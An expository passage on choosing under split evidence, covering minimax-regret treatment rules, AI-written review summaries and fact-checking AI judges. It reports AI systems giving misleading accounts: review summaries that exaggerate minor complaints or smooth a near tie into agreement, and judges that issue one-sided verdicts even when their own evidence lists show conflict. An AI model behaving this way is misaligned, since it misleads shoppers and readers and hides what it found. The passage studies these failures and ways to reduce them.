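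*Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) calculates how many patients each rule needs to keep the worst-case expected regret within a given limit. For a limit of 1 point, picking the leader requires 145 patients per treatment and the 5% test requires 3,488. For a limit of 5 points, they require 6 and 138. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) applies this method to small drug trials from early in the pandemic and again finds that picking the leader comes much closer to the best possible results than hypothesis tests do.

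### When picking the leader is the best rule

Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, worked out the minimax-regret rule exactly for several trial designs. Picking the treatment with the higher recovery rate is exactly the minimax-regret rule under these conditions:

- There are two treatments, and the trial assigns equal numbers of patients to each at random.
- Each outcome is a simple success or failure.
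- The goal is the highest average success rate, and a lost recovery counts the same whichever treatment caused it.
- No earlier knowledge rules out any pair of success rates.
- The trial's patients represent everyone who will receive the treatment, and none of the outcomes are missing.
- If the two treatments tie exactly, half of future patients get each one.

The imaginary trial meets these conditions if the doctor knows nothing else about A and B. Small departures from them can change the rule. Suppose a coin toss decides each patient's treatment and the groups come out unequal. On A, 66 of 110 patients recover (60%), and on B, 55 of 90 do (61%). The minimax-regret rule then compares A's successes plus B's failures (66 + 35 = 101) with B's successes plus A's failures (55 + 44 = 99). It picks A, although B has the higher recovery rate. If the designers fix unequal group sizes in advance,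 no formula for the rule is known, and Guggenberger and Huang approximate it by computer.

When outcomes are scores between 0 and 1, one way to keep the guarantee is to convert each score at random into a success or failure, so that a score of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7. When a new treatment is compared with an old one whose success rate is already known, picking the leader is a good approximation to the best rule.

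Trials often recruit volunteers who differ from the patients doctors will later treat. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, shows that choosing the treatment that did better in the trial is still the best rule if the trial leaves out a small enough part of the population. For 200 patients, the formula gives a limit of about 8%. If the trial represents only half the population, the 5-point lead justifies giving A to just 52.5% of patients. The worst-case expected regret is then 25 points, and recruiting more patients of the same kind would not reduce it.

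The criterion also behaves strangely when patients differ in age, sex or other recorded traits. Unless we assume that similar people respond similarly, it requires a separate choice for each group, based only on that group's results. With enough traits, most groups contain no trial patients and the data become useless. Manski reports in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that Stoye took this as a reason to doubt minimax regret, and later showed that limiting how much groups can differ makes sensible pooling possible again. But a doctor who assumes such a limit is using prior knowledge, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

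### Reasons to keep the current treatment

Claxton's approach can account for ordinary switching costs because they are part of net benefit. If retraining staff to use A would reduce health by the equivalent of 5 recoveries per 100 patients, the expected gain disappears and the service should keep B.

Choosing a treatment is harder when the decision is difficult to reverse. The service can treat adoption and research as separate questions only if it can adopt A and still run the second trial. Once A is standard, doctors may refuse to assign anyone to B at random. If adopting A would prevent the trial, keeping B while the trial runs can be the better choice. With 10,000 future patients, it is better as long as fewer than about 750 of them receive B during the trial.

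A small trial may not reveal harms that can't be undone. If A caused a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among the trial's 100 patients on A. Five extra recoveries might not be worth one death, particularly if most patients who are still ill would recover later. The average outcome can also be the wrong target. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the object of interest* (2026) considers a planner who cares about a particular point in the range of outcomes, such as how the worst-off tenth of patients fare. The best rule is then sometimes to ignore the data and either always or never use the new treatment.

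Tetenov (2009), in *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria*, gives more weight to the regret from wrongly adopting a new treatment than from wrongly rejecting it. If A is the new treatment in the imaginary trial, then with flat priors it remains the better choice until the loss from wrongly adopting it counts about six times as much as the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Under minimax regret, the loss from wrongly adopting it would have to count about 100 times as much to justify the usual 5% test. Few people would defend a ratio that high for two ordinary treatments with similar risks.

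Another argument for current practice is that doctors know more about it. This is a good reason to use a prior, but not to favour B automatically. If earlier evidence suggested that the treatments were level, give or take 5 points, A's chance of being better would fall from 76% to 66%, and A would still be the choice. If it suggested that B was ahead by 3 points, give or take 5, the combined estimate would very slightly favour B.

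Drug regulators have a further reason to demand strong evidence. A company with a new drug that is no better than the existing one has an even chance of coming out ahead in a trial. If any lead were enough for approval, and approval were worth ten times the cost of the trial, companies would profit from testing such drugs. With a 5% significance test, they would lose money on average. This justifies the strict standard that the US Food and Drug Administration applies to companies, but it hardly applies to a doctor choosing between two approved drugs.

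### A recommendation is not a finding

The claim that A is better is true or false whatever anyone plans to do, but advice to choose A if the choice must be made now depends on the treatments' drawbacks and the patient's preferences as well as the evidence. Suppose A causes nausea, and a patient would accept a 10-point lower chance of recovery to avoid it. That patient should choose B, even though A is still 76% likely to have the higher recovery rate.

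A trial too small to show which treatment is better can still help someone choose between them. Manski and Tetenov found that with one patient on each treatment, picking the one that did better has a worst-case expected regret of 12.5 points, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Someone who has to choose and has no other evidence should use that result.

Many readers will miss this distinction, and the mistake matters more as advice spreads. If doctors make twenty choices on evidence like that for A, they should expect about five to be wrong, even though all twenty can be sensible. A reference work that recorded all twenty as findings would contain about five errors, and its readers might see no need for the further trials that could correct those errors.

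An AI adviser could avoid asserting that A is better by answering a patient like this:

> The trial did not settle which treatment is better. Of 100 patients on each, 55 recovered on A and 50 on B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If you have to choose now, and cost and side effects are about the same for you, I would lean towards A. A larger trial could change that, and your doctor may know of a reason to prefer B.

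The order matters because people and software often keep only the first sentence of an answer. Here, that sentence is accurate on its own. If the answer opened with "I would lean towards A", a summary could easily turn it into "A works better". An adviser that stores its conclusions for other systems could record "better treatment: not established" separately from "choice if forced: A, assuming similar cost and side effects", so that a later system would not count the choice as evidence.

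The adviser should also fit the answer to the question. Someone who is writing an encyclopedia article and asks which treatment works better needs only the first two sentences. A patient who must start treatment tomorrow also needs the recommendation. If the adviser said only that the trial did not settle which treatment is better, the patient would probably get whatever the clinic normally prescribes. If that is B, about 5 fewer patients would be expected to recover for every 100 who ask.

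## Summaries of split reviews and public comments

Online shoppers have to choose on incomplete evidence, much of it other people's opinions. In August 2023, Amazon began condensing customer reviews into short AI-written summaries called review highlights. By December, some sellers were complaining that the summaries exaggerated criticism.

The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*, a Bloomberg article from that month, gives the example of the board game Brass Birmingham. It had 4.7 stars from more than 500 customers, but the last of the summary's three sentences reported "mixed opinions on ease of use". Only four reviews were arguably critical on that point. Bloomberg found similar problems with other products:

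| Product | Complaint | Customers complaining | Share of ratings | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls | smell | 7 of over 4,300 | 0.2% | yes, "some" |
| Mason jars | rusting lids | 16 of over 3,000 | 0.5% | yes, "some" |
| Board game | ease of use | 4 of over 500 | under 1% | yes, "mixed opinions" |
| Backpack | cheap straps | over 900 of 21,315 | 4% | no |

The complaint about the backpack was about 26 times as common as the one about the tennis balls, yet the summary left it out.

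The percentages are a little unfair to Amazon, because they include everyone who left a star rating, even people who never mentioned the point. If only eight reviewers mentioned the game's ease of use, four critical reviews would be an even split among them. But a shopper who reads "mixed opinions" will probably picture hundreds of customers divided over the rules. The summary could have prevented that by saying "Four reviewers found it hard to use."

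The feature has kept much the same form. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a paragraph that opens with "Customers say" and ends with a note that the text comes from customer reviews. Amazon says it uses only themes that recur across several verified purchases. That should keep out one-off complaints, but a theme may need only a few mentions to be reported as the view of "some customers". A camera summary that the researchers adapted for an experiment attributes most opinions to "customers" and gives no counts.

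### Where "most", "some" and "mixed" come from

The simplest way to summarize split reviews is to give a language model all of them in one prompt and ask for the main points. While writing, the model has to work out what each reviewer thinks, choose what to include and describe how common each opinion is, but it can do all this without counting. If it writes "some customers", the phrase may reflect the reviews, or it may appear only because such sentences often start that way.

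Human summarizers don't weigh opinions very well either. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, Malon (2023) used software to check how many of a product's eight Amazon reviews supported each sentence of a summary, giving no credit for trivial or repeated points. Human-written summaries scored 22% to 24%, or about two of the eight reviews. Sentences copied at random from the reviews scored 18% to 19%, while a program that searched for widely supported sentences reached 47%.

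A common fault in summaries is *opinion smoothing*, which means blending different opinions into one, usually the majority's. Suppose 40 people have reviewed a pair of headphones, and 21 of the reviews are favourable and 19 critical. Thirty reviewers mention the sound, and 27 of them like it. Another 12 reviewers call the headphones comfortable, while 14 say that the headband hurts after an hour. Eleven of those 14 mention wearing glasses, compared with only one of the 12. (Some people mention both sound and comfort.) A poor summary would be:

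> Customers like these headphones and praise the sound quality. Some find them uncomfortable.

The first sentence turns a 21–19 split into agreement. The second is true, but "some" stands for more than half of the people who mention comfort. A faithful summary would be:

> Of 40 reviewers, 21 like these headphones overall and 19 don't. Almost everyone who mentions the sound likes it. Twelve reviewers find the headphones comfortable, but 14 say the headband hurts after an hour, and 11 of those 14 wear glasses.

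If 21 of 40 reviewers like a product, "Most reviewers like it" is true, but few readers would guess that the count was so close. "Opinions are mixed" is ambiguous, because it could mean that reviewers disagree or that each of them has mixed feelings. "Reviewers are divided" is clearer, provided that the individual ratings show a real split and not 40 lukewarm customers. Printing the counts is safest. If there is no room for them, "about half" is better than "most" whenever the majority would be reversed if two or three reviewers changed their minds.

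The word "reviewers" also limits the claim to people who wrote reviews. As an estimate for all buyers, the favourable share has a margin of error of about 15 points. "Most buyers like them" would need at least 27 favourable reviews out of 40 to pass the usual 95% test, and that test assumes a random sample of buyers, which the reviewers aren't.

Summaries can also change the overall tone, though not always in the same direction. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. The most common change, from positive to neutral, happened in 6% to 7% of cases with three of the models and 21% with the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3.

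Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that TripAdvisor's summaries for 905 American hotels were more positive than the guests' reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars, where split opinions are most likely.

Part of this gap may come from the measuring tool, VADER, which adds up the positive and negative words in a text and compresses the total to fit the scale. A summary with ten moderately positive words and five equally strong negative ones scores about 0.93, even though a third of its judgments are critical. A faithful summary of a hotel with divided reviews could therefore score as far too positive.

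### Merging opinions before writing

One way to prevent smoothing is to combine the opinions before the model starts writing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, University of Sheffield, 2026) tested this on critics' reviews of 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of 94 reviews per film. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found explicitly opposed views on at least one aspect in about 40% of the films. Among 94 critics, somebody will dissent on almost everything, so the model must have required more than a single dissenter.

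Their method, *belief merging*, comes from logic and works as follows:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
2. A program lists every possible set of verdicts on the seven aspects. With two values for each aspect, there are 128.
3. For each set, the program counts the disagreements with each critic and adds them up.
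4. It keeps the set with the smallest total. If several sets tie, it averages them.
5. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence, and then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

For the headphones, "good overall" contradicts 19 reviewers and "bad overall" contradicts 21, so the program chooses "good". On comfort, "comfortable" contradicts 14 and "uncomfortable" contradicts 12, so it chooses "uncomfortable". The summary would then praise the sound, criticise the comfort and recommend the headphones, without mentioning any disagreement among reviewers.

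The paper presents belief merging as an alternative to majority voting. But its formula adds up the disagreements separately for each aspect, and nothing links one aspect to another, so it amounts to a majority vote on each. A 21–19 split produces the same verdict as a 40–0 one, and only an exact tie gives a different result.

They compared merging with two methods in which the model combines the opinions itself. In one, it gets all the reviews and an instruction to synthesise them. In the other, it first answers questions about the reviews. GPT-4.1, acting as an AI judge, then scored the summaries out of 10 for how clearly they expressed disagreement:

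| Model writing the summary | All reviews at once | Questions first | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | not tested | 5.13 |

Merging helped the two Llama models a lot, partly because they sometimes failed at the basic task. For one film, both produced programming instructions instead of a summary. The Qwen models did about as well with all the reviews at once as with merging. GPT-5 did worse with merging, probably because the seven verdicts leave out minority views that it would otherwise have mentioned.

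Scores above 6 are surprising for a method that discards the split on each aspect. The judge probably gave merged summaries credit for contrasting one aspect with another, such as fine acting with a weak plot, even though every critic could agree on both points. The researchers also inspected summaries for 50 films and saw the same pattern as the judge, but they picked films on which the judge's scores had clearly diverged. So there is good evidence that merging makes weak models more reliable, but very little that it preserves near ties.

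### Counting first

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) used *frequency-framed prompting*, which tells a model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a balanced summary reflecting those frequencies. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about a 30% probability. The researchers tested the method on sets of eight Amazon reviews and sets of 30 political tweets, some evenly divided and others split 75% to 25%.

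The counting instruction gave mixed results on its own and worked better alongside others, such as telling the model to think step by step. One of the study's measures compares the balance of a summary's sentences with the balance of the reviews, and a lower score means a fairer summary. Adding the counting instruction to the step-by-step one improved GPT-4o-mini's score on product reviews from 30.2 to 25.9, but worsened Llama 8B's from 25.5 to 30.0. In an example from the study, Llama 8B skipped the counting, while the 70B version counted first as instructed. These models are now old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

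Counting helped most with lopsided sets of reviews, so it may help less with near ties. The summaries were fairest when the researchers supplied the true counts in the prompt. This suggests combining the two approaches. A model could label each review, ordinary software could count the labels, and the writing model could then receive "21 favourable, 19 critical" instead of a verdict.

Labelling errors would still matter. If the model mislabels one headphone review in 20 at random, the count has about a 14% chance of putting the critics ahead and a 23% chance of showing an exact tie. Such errors can easily make a summary wrong if it names the larger side, but not if it reports a roughly even split.

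Fairer summaries may also be worse in other ways. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tested an earlier prompting method that asks models to follow the distribution of opinions. According to an AI judge's ratings, this method seriously reduced the factual accuracy of summaries by two of three small models. Li and colleagues instead trained models on pairs of summaries, one fairer than the other, which preserved quality. In 30 comparisons with a more standard training method, human judges preferred the new method's summaries 18 times and the standard method's 9 times. If the methods were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight.

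### Public comments

Smoothing could do more harm in public consultations, where officials may base policy on a summary of thousands of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing such summaries. For each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote their opinions. Five models then summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on several measures, including how well it represented their view.

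The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how a person would rate a summary. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models. The models' average scores were fairly similar, ranging from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To study minority opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented people who answered yes less well than they represented everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software picked out the unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed gaps of only 0.001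 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

A proportionate summary should produce some gap, because a short summary can reasonably leave out an argument that one person in 50 makes. The gaps also depend on a scoring model that agrees only moderately with people.

A bigger limitation for near ties is that neither minority was the smaller side of a close vote. One was made up of people who thought their view was unusual, including some whose comments were quite ordinary. The other was made up of people with unusual arguments, whichever side they were on. The two groups barely overlapped. A summary could represent both well and still describe a 52–48 split on tariffs as broad support.

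The word "most" can also mislead in summaries of consultations. Commenters are usually self-selected, and campaigns may have encouraged them to comment, so a count of 5,200 comments to 4,800 is weak evidence of public opinion.

### How summaries affect readers

The best-known experiment on readers is in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), a later version of the study of electronics reviews. People read either a product review or an AI-written summary of it, then decided whether they would buy the product. The abstract describes readers of the summaries as "32% more likely" to buy. Live Science reported that 83.7% of them would buy, against 52.3% of those who read the originals (*Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*). The gap is about 31 percentage points, so readers of the summaries were about 60% more likely to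 buy.

The experiment had 70 participants, according to *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, UC San Diego's own account. The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the review's tone, for example from negative to positive. The result therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can influence people, but is weak evidence about the effect of a typical one.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 278 people, who rated four products on five-point scales. Each person saw a product description, then read an AI summary and a set of customer reviews in either order. The summaries moved people's attitudes toward the summary's view by an average of 0.64 points. The summaries had more than twice as much influence when people read them before the reviews, which is the order on sites that put the summary at the top.

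Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, so for the board game, an exaggerated complaint may hurt a seller more than exaggerated praise would help. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people gave more weight to the reviews. But the experiment used only summaries that were almost entirely positive or entirely negative, so it did not test how shoppers respond to a summary that reports an even split.

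Printing the numbers can also do harm. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues on social media discussions, in which AI summaries led readers to see polarised threads as balanced. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers more likely to side with the majority. If 21 to 19 has the same effect, readers may treat a two-person lead as a reason to buy. Giving both counts is probably safer than "53% recommend", which makes the majority look more solid than it is, but that would need testing.

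### Shoppers who want a bottom line

Faithful summaries of split reviews may be useful to shoppers, despite the objection that nobody wants to read them. Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023) describes a reporter looking at two ant control products with more than 100,000 reviews. The summary for one, an ant bait, praised its appearance and performance and added that some people complained about stickiness. Anastasiya Ghosh, interviewed for the piece, thought such summaries would be very helpful. Amazon told Bloomberg that they help customers find what they want and increase sales.

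Higher sales are poor evidence that summaries are accurate, since distorted summaries in the San Diego experiment also made people more willing to buy. But shoppers have limited time. The faithful summary of the headphones is 43 words long, compared with 13 for the poor one, and many people would stop reading it before they reached the part about glasses.

A bottom line doesn't have to hide the split, though. A shopper comparing two pairs of headphones wants to know which one is more likely to please. "About half of reviewers like them" answers that perfectly well, particularly if 34 of 40 reviewers like the other pair. And a real split often has a cause that makes the advice more useful than a general verdict would be:

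> Good sound, but reviewers split on comfort. Check the return policy if you wear glasses.

This summary has 15 words, two more than the poor one. Its first sentence is a finding about the reviews, and its second is a recommendation that shoppers without glasses can ignore. The extra effort is mostly in the preparation, because a person or a system has to label 40 reviews and notice who is complaining.

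## Fact-checking models allowed to answer "conflicting evidence"

A fact-check usually ends in a ruling, which leaves less room for both sides than a product summary does. Many automated fact-checkers finish with an AI judge, a language model that reads a claim and the evidence and picks a label. If the only labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", none of them is accurate when there is good evidence on both sides.

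*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. The dataset holds 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators wrote questions about each claim, answered them from web sources and then chose a label. Only 6% to 8% of the claims have the new label.

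Xu tested whether AI judges use the "conflicting evidence" label when they should. The sample has 285 AVeriTeC claims: 150 labelled conflicting, 35 with insufficient evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. An ordinary sample of that size would contain only about 20 conflicting claims, too few to study.

Every judge received all the questions and answers that the annotators had collected, so it always had both sides without having to search. A system that does its own searching may return "refutes" only because it never found the supporting sources.

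### One-sided verdicts

One of the conflicting claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body's tissues. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. Given both parts, a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

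The panel, which decided by majority vote, gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Four newer judges, each working alone, did so more often: 21.3% for Mistral Small 4, 29.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

These rates are lower than a developer would get by only adding a label to the allowed answers, because the instructions were written to favor "conflicting". They listed four situations that call for it, told the judge not to label a mixed case "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Under neutral instructions, which only named and briefly explained the four labels, the four newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59.3% to 64.4% of the conflicting claims.

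The detailed instructions probably led models to mislabel more clear claims as "conflicting". Xu reports in one place that the neutral wording produced fewer of these errors, by 2 to 15 in 100, and in another that the detailed wording produced fewer. The first account is more plausible, since instructions that favour a label should increase its use everywhere.

The panel of judges also gave one-sided verdicts on 6 of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence, about the same rate as on claims with conflicting evidence. Scoring that rewards guesses may be one cause, but the study did not test this.

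Models small enough to run on one machine used the label even less. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 300 AVeriTeC claims, with the annotated evidence mixed in among passages about other claims. The judges each got between 0 and 7 of the 45 conflicting claims right, and a vote over five readings by the best judge got 6 right. In a more elaborate procedure, some models proposed quotations for and against the claim and another audited them. This procedure got none right, whichever models filled the roles. Some of the judges' misses were not one-sided verdicts, since the weakest judge must have answered "not enough information" on at least 20 of the 45.

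### Recognizing a conflict and reporting it

A judge might give a one-sided verdict because it failed to detect the conflict, or because it detected the conflict and chose one side anyway. To tell which, Xu gave each newer judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation, without the earlier verdict or the list of labels. The judge had to report whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each.

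When allowed to answer "conflicting evidence", GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given one-sided verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both models were selective, because on clear claims that they had judged correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict only 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 12%.

The probe failed for the other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. It needed to find a conflict in at least 70% of the claims that the judge itself had labelled conflicting, but it found one in only 56% and 54% of them, respectively. It is still unclear whether these judges detect conflicts that they don't report.

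The probe shows that two models could recognize these conflicts, but not that they had done so when they gave their verdicts, because a pointed question can lead a model to notice something that played no part in its first answer. In a more direct test by Xu, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with that list in front of it. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of them its list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 such verdicts, and its list contained opposing evidence in 23.

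### What the remedies left unsolved

The table compares the remedies that Xu tried with the three-model panel. "Clear claims" are the 100 labelled supported or refuted.

| Method | One-sided verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on 100 clear claims |
|---|---|---|
| No "conflicting" label | 133 | 95 |
| "Conflicting" label, majority vote | 28 | 78 |
| Any "conflicting" vote decides | 15 | 67 |
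| Average confidence of at least 0.90 | 16 | 65 |
| Block if any part of the claim is mixed | 15 | 65 |
| Block mixed claims, and confidence of at least 0.85 | 13 | 64 |

Adding the label, with its detailed instructions, helped far more than anything else, but it also led the panel to mislabel 17 of the 100 clear claims as conflicting.

Complete votes exist for 27 of the 28 one-sided verdicts. All three judges agreed on 14 of these, but in the other 13, majority voting overruled one judge who had answered "conflicting". For the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest, one judge answered "conflicting" because the police in Northern Ireland treat some flag displays as a public-order matter, while the other two answered "refutes". Letting any single "conflicting" vote decide would have prevented these 13 one-sided verdicts, but it would also have lost 11 correct ones.

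Another remedy used a separate model to break each claim into parts and mark each part as supported, refuted, mixed or insufficient. A mixed part blocked the verdict. This stopped 13 of the 28 one-sided verdicts, but the model also flagged 21 of the 100 clear claims. The rule treats trivial and important parts of a claim alike. For example, the evidence strongly supported a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, but the model blocked the verdict over a side detail.

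Having the newer judges list the evidence before deciding had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts but wrongly labeled 11 more clear claims as conflicting. With the same change, gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer one-sided verdicts without that increase in errors, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

Once the label is available, each further remedy in the table loses roughly one correct verdict for every one-sided verdict it prevents. That ratio comes from a sample in which more than half the claims are conflicting, whereas in AVeriTeC's development set only 7.6% are conflicting and 85.4% are clear. If the panel's rates carried over to 1,000 such claims, letting any "conflicting" vote decide would prevent about 7 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but lose about 94 correct verdicts on clear ones. Even under majority voting, the panel would answer "conflicting" about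 214 times and match the annotators' label only 59 of those times. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test set in which 1.7% of claims are conflicting, so the proportion of matches would be even lower there.

### Low confidence, missing evidence and conflict

A confidence threshold of 0.90 cut the panel's one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 28 to 16. A threshold high enough to remove many more would also have discarded many good verdicts, because the 28 had an average confidence of 0.90, close to the 0.93 average for correct verdicts on clear claims. The mask verdict, at 0.96, would have passed even a threshold of 0.95. The panel's confidence was well calibrated on clear claims, so poor calibration wasn't the cause.

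The same threshold worked much better on claims with insufficient evidence, where it cut one-sided verdicts from 6 to at most 1. Six cases are very few, but the difference makes sense because insufficient evidence gives a judge little reason to favour any answer, while conflicting evidence can still clearly favour one side.

Low confidence justifies withholding a verdict because the verdict may be wrong. Conflicting evidence can also justify it, since even a verdict for the stronger side can leave out something the reader needs to know. Setting a confidence threshold to guarantee a low error rate addresses conflicting evidence only if omitting the other side counts as an error.

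Further searching helps only when evidence is missing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims against small collections of annotated evidence. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate searches used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve accuracy, because the remaining errors came after the search.

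Searching more material can make a judge less likely to withhold a verdict. For 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the judge in that study gave the right answer 49 times when it searched about 50 passages but only 14 times when it searched all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors in the larger search were verdicts for one side.

Further research can resolve some conflicts, for example by showing that one source is out of date. Xu's second dataset pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, and many of its "conflicts" may just be updates. In such cases, the missing evidence is about when the sources were written or which one is more reliable.

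### Separating a verdict from its release

An AI judge's verdict normally becomes the system's answer automatically. Xu proposes that one component produce the verdict and another decide whether to release it. If the second component withholds the verdict, the system could search again or pass the claim to a person.

The last row of the table shows a simple version of this design, which checks the parts of the claim for mixed evidence and then checks the panel's confidence. It did barely better than a confidence threshold alone, and slightly worse at some other settings. The check for mixed evidence did add information, since combining it with confidence identified verdicts on conflicting claims better than confidence alone. But with only 285 claims, Xu could not turn that into a reliably better rule for releasing verdicts.

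Pavlíček and colleagues used a stricter release check, a program that replaced any verdict that broke its rules with "not enough information". In their main test it changed 24 verdicts, removing 10 correct ones and fixing 5 errors. One rule required a judge to answer "conflicting" if and only if it had marked passages as pointing both ways. This rule worked well, changing five verdicts that were all wrong and correcting three of them.

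Most of the damage came from a rule about quoted statements, which withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Words such as "said" and "declared" triggered the rule, so it treated a claim about when a Wisconsin county's first coronavirus case "had been declared" as a quotation.

The program also detected verdicts that contradicted the judge's reasoning. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". The program withheld the verdict, which was better than releasing it. In all five such cases, however, the judge's assessment of the passages pointed to the right answer. A release check that can only block verdicts loses these answers, so it should also be able to send a claim back to the judge.

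### What counts as conflicting

All of Xu's rates assume that the "conflicting" labels are right, but nobody has independently validated those labels. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had 100 claims annotated again, the two sets of labels matched on about 71, judging by the published agreement score. They gave no separate figure for conflicting claims. Xu began an audit in which two reviewers looked for claims whose conflict a fact-checker should leave unresolved. Out of 20 claims, one reviewer chose three and the other chose two, with none in common. A separate reading found that 9 of the 20 were too vague to be definitely true or false, often because they gave no date.

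The samples are also small, so the panel's 18.7% has a 95% interval from 13% to 26%. Results can even vary with the hosting service. When run through two services, gpt-oss-120b gave the same verdict on only 78% of claims, and its rate of one-sided verdicts differed by 9.5 points.

The panel's "refutes" label for the mask claim is debatable but at least defensible. The American Lung Association says there is no evidence that masks cause low oxygen levels, and its warning about N-95 masks concerns a build-up of carbon dioxide, not hypoxia. Rappler, a Philippine news site, first rated a very similar claim "partly false" because of the risk to some patients, then changed the rating to "false" after deciding the evidence for that risk was too weak. Valverde (2020), in *Masks do not kill people and do not reduce blood oxygen levels*, rated a more extreme claim "false" while still reporting the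 N-95 warning. Full Fact's *Ordinary face masks are not harmful* rated a related claim "partly false", citing evidence about N-95 masks.

Evidence can also conflict without being evenly balanced. Akhtar and colleagues cite the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. Emissions fell by about 12% between 2007 and 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Even if all greenhouse gases had risen that much, the increase would have undone only a quarter of the fall. The annotators labelled the claim conflicting, but a reader who saw only that label might think the evidence was nearly tied.

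A short explanation avoids this, and it can still include a verdict on the part that the evidence settles. For the mask claim, a fact-checker could write:

> Masks do not cause hypoxia in healthy people. Wearing an N-95 mask for a long time may raise carbon dioxide levels in people with lung disease, who should ask their doctor.

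## Close votes among repeated answers and panels of AI judges

Xu's fact-checking panel decided by majority vote, which sometimes hid the finding of the one judge that had detected a conflict. Developers use majority votes for many other tasks and collect the votes in two main ways. In *self-consistency*, they ask one model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and keep the most frequent final answer. In a panel, they ask each of several AI judges once.

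### An 11 to 9 vote

Suppose a developer gives a model a lease and asks it 20 times whether the tenant may sublet. The model answers yes 11 times and no 9 times. How likely is it that yes would still be ahead if the developer kept asking forever?

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the probability that more than half of answers would be yes in the long run. The calculation starts from a flat prior on the long-run share of yes answers and updates it on the votes. For 11 yes votes and 9 no votes, the probability is about 67%, which equals the chance of getting at most 11 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin.

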